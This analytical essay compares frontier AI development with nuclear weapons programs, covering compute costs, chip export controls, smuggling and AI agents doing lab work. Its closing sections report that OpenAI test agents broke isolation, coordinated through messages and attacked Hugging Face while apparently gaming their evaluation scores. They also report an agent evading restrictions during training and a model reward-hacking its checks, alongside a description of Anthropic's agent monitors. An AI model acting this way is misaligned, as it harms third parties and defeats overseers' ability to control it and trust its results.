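SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them would cost another $944 million. The server figure alone is nearly 300 times the quoted cost of V3. The estimate depends on how many chips SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had, which the company has not confirmed. The $1.6 billion also can't be attributed to V3 alone, because DeepSeek shared chips with the hedge fund that financed it and could use them for many models over several years.

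Repeating the successful run would cost about $5.6 million for somebody who already had the training recipe, a tested cluster and people who knew how to use it. The larger figure is closer to the cost of maintaining an organization that can develop such a model.

Cost figures for nuclear weapons also depend on what they include. Brookings divides the Manhattan Project's cost by the four bombs it produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, although a fifth bomb would have cost far less once the plants were running. Because that average includes the cost of the plants, it isn't comparable with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, which covers almost nothing except renting GPUs.

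### An AI project on the Manhattan scale

The whole Manhattan Project is better compared with the whole AI industry. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, by the Financial Times' count, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. TechRadar cites a lower estimate of $650 billion from the investment firm Bridgewater.

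The $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend is about 20 times the Manhattan Project's total cost in today's dollars, but the American economy is now much larger. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4 percent of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, was about $122 billion a year in mid-2025. The planned spending is about six times that. However, some of the money goes abroad or to projects other than AI, and the companies are competing with one another rather than working on a single project.

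Berg and Ho asked what a single American project could do with such sums. They imagined the government starting it, and most private computing resources coming under its control. For their main calculation they took the Apollo moon program's peak share of GDP, 0.8 percent, or $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. A dollar spent on H100 chips buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips at 40 percent of their theoretical speed and a doubling from less precise arithmetic, the total is

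0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

A higher estimate, based on projected Nvidia sales, was that the United States could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. The final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. This run would use about 500 times the compute of xAI's Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

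This would actually be an Apollo-sized project. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the first calculation gives half as much computation, about 6 × 10^28 operations, or 150 times the amount used to train Grok 3.

The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this much power, since energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They are less sure it could get the chips, because a war over Taiwan might both prompt such a project and cut off its supply of them.

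Berg and Ho's estimate deliberately focuses on physical limits and assumes ample money and political support, so it doesn't show that an organization could use the chips well. They acknowledge that a much larger run needs preliminary experiments that take time, and they mention that GPT-4.5 needed more time and effort than OpenAI expected. Meta estimated that restarting all the chips after every failure would have wasted more than half its training time on 100,000 chips. A project with 27 million chips would have to solve that problem on a far larger scale.

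A government project would also have to combine companies that work in different ways. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing resources would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute. But Anthropic alone uses four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Even if a government took control of all these chips in a day, its engineers would still need to make them work together on one model.

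### What headcounts leave out

The Manhattan Project had to manage more people than its peak workforce of 125,310, because workers kept leaving. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, though some may have been hired more than once. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and others left because of the working or living conditions. Managers had to keep recruiting and training people to maintain the same workforce.

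The Manhattan Project also had to house its workers. The National Park Service notes that private contractors built and managed whole towns for the project, with schools, shops and hospitals. Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents by 1945. An AI company can leave nearly all of this work to its suppliers and to the city where its employees live.

Knowing that a bomb was possible didn't make the workforce needed to build one much smaller. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet program used about 600,000 people, even though it had a detailed description of the American bomb. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1, with a staff that SemiAnalysis put at about 150.

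But DeepSeek's headcount doesn't include the people who made its chips. Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses, together employ well over 100,000 people, and the makers of memory and electrical equipment employ many more. These companies also serve other customers, so nobody can say how many of their staff work for AI developers. What developers pay for computing is a better guide to how much they depend on suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites two estimates for Anthropic. Reuters, relying on an earlier, confidential prospectus, reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. MarketWatch put the potential total at up to $807 billion by combining firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic blacked out the total in its public filing,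 so neither estimate can be checked against an official figure.

Headcounts can also overstate the size of an AI laboratory. Many employees sell products, run the finances or recruit, and at Anthropic these groups have grown faster than the technical staff. Some of the technical staff also work on products rather than on training models. South Africa's weapons organization was similar in this respect. Of its roughly 100 employees in the early 1980s, about 40 worked directly on the weapons and only 20 built them. Most of the others handled administration and security.

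AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have made staff counts harder to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, so this ratio doesn't measure Anthropic's effective staff, but a company's headcount in 2026 represents more work than the same headcount did two years earlier.

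Growth may be a better sign of organizational difficulty than size. Los Alamos went from a plan for 43 people to about 3,000 technical staff in less than three years. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. In both cases most of the staff were new, and managers had to assign roles while the work was under way. A developer that stays at 150 people avoids much of this difficulty.

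South Africa's weapons organization was about as small as DeepSeek, and its program was the fastest of the later ones. But its government also had to run an enrichment plant. In August 1979 a chemical reaction inside the plant shut it down, and operators did not withdraw highly enriched uranium again until July 1981, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. Even then, the weapons builders completed less than one bomb a year, because the plant could not supply enough uranium for more. DeepSeek does not have to build or repair such a plant, but it can train large models only if somebody will sell or rent it the chips.

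## Are advanced chips to AI what fissile material was to the bomb?

Governments that want to keep a rival from building frontier models mostly try to deny it chips, much as they tried to keep enriched uranium and plutonium from bomb programs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the comparison. An enrichment plant turns uranium into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, into material for a bomb. Similarly, a factory turns raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model. All these steps are slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them.

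Klyman and Piliero treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips process data. This makes a chip more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. A state with few centrifuges can still enrich enough uranium for a bomb by running them for long enough, and analysts call the minimum time this takes its "breakout time". A developer with few chips can also run them for longer, but the frontier will have advanced by the time it finishes.

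Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both combine a scarce physical input with information that is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips better than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are objects they can count and withhold. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricts goods with both nuclear and other uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

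### The companies that make AI chips

Haydn Belfield, who also worked on that paper, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that many of these steps have one to three companies.

| Step | Leading companies | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Arranging billions of transistors, and writing the software that developers use to program them |
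| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Checking a design before anyone pays to make it |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Printing very fine patterns on silicon with light |
| Fabrication | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Carrying out a thousand or more steps with very few defects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacking memory chips so that they can supply data quickly |
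| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Joining the processor and the memory into one part |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which chip manufacturers need for the finest patterns. It buys mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and has to make these parts and those of many other suppliers work together in one machine. ASML delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chip manufacturers did not use the technology for mass production until about 2019.

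Fabrication also takes a lot of organization. If a chip takes 1,000 steps to make and each step leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, only about 37 percent will work at the end (0.999^1000). At 99.99 percent per step, about 90 percent will work. Engineers improve these rates by finding many small faults, which is difficult if staff are afraid to report them. Even rich and experienced manufacturers struggle with this. Intel began mass-producing one generation of chips about three years late, and TSMC overtook it. But a factory can still sell the chips that work, even if most don't.

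### Where the comparison fails

Countries that make weapons-grade uranium don't sell it on the open market, but Nvidia sells its chips to any customer that can pay and is legally allowed to buy them. The closest nuclear counterpart is the trade in reactor fuel. Enrichment companies sell their services to power station owners and deliver uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, whereas Nvidia's customers decide what to train on their chips.

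Chips also have so many uses that a government can hardly ban them all. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of an Nvidia graphics card weak enough for American rules to permit. At list prices, the order would cost over $35 billion.

A first bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, but no particular number of chips separates success from failure in AI. Denying a developer chips therefore holds it back by degrees, and any threshold a government sets is somewhat arbitrary.

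Unlike enriched uranium, which keeps almost indefinitely, chips lose value as better ones appear. Nvidia's H200, which the United States has licensed for China, is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A country that smuggled in a large stock in 2024 would have to keep smuggling to stay near the frontier. Still, old chips can rise in value when buyers have few alternatives. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

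Published weights weaken the analogy most, because they let people use a model without the chips that trained it. American officials had planned to require export licences for some weights. In November 2026 they formally withdrew that control, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What can a developer rent?

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour or under longer contracts. A customer can rent anything from one eight-chip server to a cluster of several thousand chips. The cloud company provides the building, electricity, cooling and network, and replaces broken machines. It usually also supplies software for storing data and assigning jobs. The customer brings the data and training code, saves checkpoints, and works out why a model has stopped improving.

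Prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract. The table estimates the cost of several training runs from their published sizes, at $2 per chip-hour, the rate that Ai2 and DeepSeek both assumed. It also shows how long each run would take on 750 H100s, which is about as much computing power as a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need an American licence.

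| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, main run | 0.28 million | $0.55 million | 15 days |
| Olmo 3, largest model | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | 11 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 5 months |
| Llama 3 405B, 54 days of pretraining | 21 million | $42 million | 3.2 years |
| An imagined run on 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216 million | $432 million | 33 years |

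These times are approximate because the runs used slightly different chips and large clusters waste more time. The costs also leave out experiments. Even so, a small company or modest government agency could afford to rent enough chips for the first three runs.

A developer can't rent 100,000 chips for a training run at short notice, because cloud companies don't keep that many idle on one network. It has to reserve them well in advance, often before the data centre is finished, so it must forecast its needs and convince the supplier that it can pay. Belfield thinks that if compute keeps growing at its recent rate, almost no company in the world will be able to carry out frontier runs.

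### American rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. It rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

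In January 2026, BIS began to consider case by case whether to license chips rated below 21,000, which it had previously presumed it would refuse (BIS, 2026). The limit admits Nvidia's H200 but excludes its newer Blackwell chips. Among other conditions, exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

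Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Chinese companies had sought, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that sellers had delivered none by May and very few by July.

Part of the reason is that Beijing doesn't want Chinese companies to rely on American technology. In November, CNA's sources said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while China withheld approval to import them. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. It has since stopped these shipments.

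BIS then restricted rented chips. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese developer could perhaps spread small experiments over several unconnected sites, but it couldn't train one very large model that way.

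Renting had become an important source of compute for China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The new rule could cut that supply sharply if BIS enforces it. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

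Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it. The three bills would give Congress more say over chip sales, make chipmakers track where their chips go, and press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and close to what xAI had at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

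Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first started with the cases in indictments and press reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false accusations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate, about 700,000, was the likely number of dealers in China multiplied by the number of chips each might sell.

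The two results are fairly close, but both rely on some of the same press reports. The first also depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes make up almost nine-tenths of the known cases. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other allegation is based on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

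Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. According to a congressman who was present, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in sworn testimony in December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Huang denied selling restricted chips to a customer he expected to divert them.

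A smuggled AI server requires less of its buyer than a smuggled enrichment plant, because it arrives assembled and runs software that engineers around the world already know. Some buyers may even get the manufacturer's help. Epoch AI quotes a report that one broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was installed properly.

Smuggling is still expensive. If a $900,000 server with eight H200s ran continuously for four years, the hardware alone would cost about $3.20 per chip-hour, compared with about $1.07 if the server cost a third as much. A company with enough money can pay the difference, though it will get fewer chips for its budget and can't be sure of the next delivery.

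Chinese developers have evidently gained access to advanced chips. A study described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether smugglers brought the chips into China or the developers legally rented them abroad. Either way, export controls did not stop Moonshot from building Kimi K3, though they may help explain why it had too few chips to serve all its customers.

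### Can China make its own?

Chinese factories produce far less computing power than Nvidia's suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), export controls on equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the older 7-nanometre generation of technology. CFR calculates that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is expanding production and improving its chips so quickly. CFR wants the controls to stay, but its calculation favors Huawei by assuming twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate.

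Much of Huawei's early output depended on foreign-made parts. SemiAnalysis found that the company relied in 2024 and 2025 on a stock of chips TSMC had made in Taiwan. John Moolenaar, an American congressman who favours strict controls, claimed that Huawei had used shell companies to get parts from Taiwan and South Korea. In The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he predicted that Huawei's next chip would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make all of it.

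SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to expand enough to replace the Taiwanese supply. High-bandwidth memory could then become the tighter limit, since Chinese companies had barely begun to make it and BIS restricted exports of it in 2024. SMIC also depends on foreign equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, although it can't sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there.

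Chinese chips are also harder to use, as DeepSeek reportedly found with Huawei's. In 2025 Epoch AI considered large training runs on them difficult, though not impossible, because the chips had many defects and were spread among different developers.

Huang argues that the controls will eventually defeat their purpose, because they give Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve. Nvidia profits from selling to China, so he has a financial interest in making this argument. But Chinese engineers have already made 7-nanometre chips without ASML's best machines, and the shortage of better chips gives their customers a reason to accept worse ones while the engineers learn. The controls probably strengthen China's chip industry in the long run, even though they leave its AI developers short of compute now.

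### Borrowed capacity

A developer that buys Nvidia chips benefits from the work of ASML, TSMC and hundreds of other suppliers without managing any of it. A badly run state can buy them as easily as a well-run one if it has the money and the suppliers' governments allow the sale. It may still waste the chips, but it doesn't need an organization capable of making them. Most bomb programs, by contrast, had to produce their own fissile material.

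A country that loses access to foreign chips needs much more organizational capacity. Making advanced chips is probably harder than making fissile material. Pakistan and North Korea both produced fissile material with some foreign help, but no country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. The United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and China has not caught up despite its size, wealth and many engineers. Iran and North Korea face the same American restrictions with far fewer engineers and much less industry, so they have little prospect of building a chip industry. They would have to smuggle chips, rent small numbers, or use models that others have trained.

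## Can AI systems supply the organizational capacity a developer lacks?

A developer that rents its chips may be able to rent some of its engineering too. AI agents can now write code, run experiments and explain technical problems. If they could do most of the work of a good laboratory's staff, a badly run developer could rent much of the organizational capacity it lacks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The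 agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### How much of the work do agents do?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells these agents and so has an interest in good results.

| Measure | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic, from its code records |
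| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| Output with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, compared with no AI | 4 times (March 2026) | Median estimate of 130 research staff |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, from internal records |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (October 2026) | METR, from Anthropic's data |

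The 80 percent figure is Claude's share of the lines of code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Before February 2025, that share was a low single-digit percentage. Anthropic considers 80 percent conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. But a count of lines doesn't measure how much each line matters. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

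The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at AL4 was under 1 percent in February, and Anthropic found no work at AL5.

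In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

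KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The greater weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

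### Faster engineering, slow decisions

Even if individual estimates were right, a company would speed up less than its engineers do. The parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose two teams each have eight weeks of engineering to do. The well-run team also spends two weeks on decisions and reviews. The badly run team spends six, because its managers quarrel over priorities and delay approvals. Agents then do the engineering eight times as fast, in one week. The well-run team's total time falls from 10 weeks to 3 (p = 0.8, S = 3.3), and the badly run team's falls from 14 weeks to 7 (p = 0.57, S = 2).

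Agents halve the time the badly run team needs to reach a fixed goal. But they speed up its rival even more, so the team goes from taking 1.4 times as long as the rival to taking 2.3 times as long. Agents could therefore make it easier for a badly run developer to catch up with an existing model but harder for it to keep pace with the frontier.

Anthropic has run into this problem itself. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic has automated part of the reviewing, and estimates that an automatic check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Agents can take over some of the slow work too, but someone still has to decide which ideas to drop.

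### What agents replace

Agents replace engineering labour best when somebody can easily check the result. One engineer supervised agents that ported Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting suits agents because the old version shows what the new one has to do, and programmers can test one against the other. Improvements to the speed of training code are also easy to check. On a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude made a small training program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that real training runs wouldn't speed up by the same amount.

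Agents also supply some know-how. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days. Hugging Face and OpenAI both needed experienced engineers to trace faults of this kind. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, but a developer without such engineers would gain from an agent that can sometimes find these faults.

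The evidence on research is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But it took experts in the subject to see what was wrong, and a developer without them might have accepted both results and built on them.

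Anthropic tested judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

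An agent may help a mediocre researcher more than a good one, which is encouraging for a weak developer. But a team that always followed the agent would replace many of its good decisions with worse ones. To avoid this, the team has to recognize which of its own decisions are good, and a weak team is likely to be poor at that.

### Disputes and bad news

This evidence doesn't show agents settling disputes like those that hurt Meta's Llama 4. An agent can test two rival designs overnight and report which did better, but it has no authority over the losing team, and a senior manager can still insist on including that team's work. Agents also can't obtain an export licence or persuade a cloud company to reserve 100,000 chips.

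An AI agent has no job or family to protect, so where staff are as frightened as they were in Iraq's nuclear program, agents might give more truthful technical reports than the staff do. But reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the check on its work instead of doing the task, as Cursor found with Composer 2.5. Employees also usually pass the reports on to the director, and they may still leave out the bad news.

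Agents may even make it harder for people to learn from one another. One Anthropic employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and now ask Claude. Tacit knowledge spreads partly through such contact. Another employee had not written any code for about five months. If junior engineers no longer get practice writing code and helping each other, a company may eventually run short of people who can judge the agents' work, though it is too early for evidence of this.

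### Who can run the most agents?

Any developer can rent a released model, but those with more compute can run more agents and test more of their ideas. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that frontier companies could use this advantage to speed up their own research, which might widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. It thought the gains then were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. METR's later estimate suggests the gains have become substantial at Anthropic.

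If a leader now makes 1.9 years of progress each year, measured at the old pace, and a follower still makes one, then after a year the follower is another 0.9 years of old-pace progress behind. The follower can limit this by using agents itself, but they may not be the best ones. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased, with training runs that ended between July and October. Competitors therefore could not rent the agents that Anthropic's staff were using.

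Anthropic also keeps secret much of what it has learned about using AI agents. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing exactly what was accelerating its AI development would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A developer that is behind and rents agents therefore still has to find out how to organize research around them.

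This could change if agents stop needing direction. McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It also saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts models that can build their own successors less than a year away. Such models would replace much more of a weak developer's staff, but they would be most valuable to whoever had the most chips.

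### Supervising thousands of agents

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, software checks every action before an agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked at least 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and sends about 50 of the most serious to people.

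People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and depend on the software to choose the right ones. Somebody has to build that system, test whether it misses problems, and have the authority to stop valuable work when it finds one. Monitoring also competes with research for chips. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI-led research and development, compared with 6 percent of its compute for all AI research and development.

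OpenAI's supervision of its agents failed that summer. Between July 11 and 13, agents that it was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

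OpenAI had to stop the agents, reconstruct what they had done and explain it to the company they had attacked. It also let two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident and publish their findings. OpenAI then gave up some progress by pausing some training, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

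Despite the new safeguards, another agent got around OpenAI's restrictions during a training run on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI had trouble controlling its agents even though it was rich, had many experienced engineers and was already alert to the danger.

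A developer indifferent to the harm could skip the pauses and keep training, which might save it several weeks. But it would risk misjudging its own models. METR concluded that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. A developer that failed to notice such behaviour could mistake a model's manipulated score for real ability, and then use that model to do the research for its next one.
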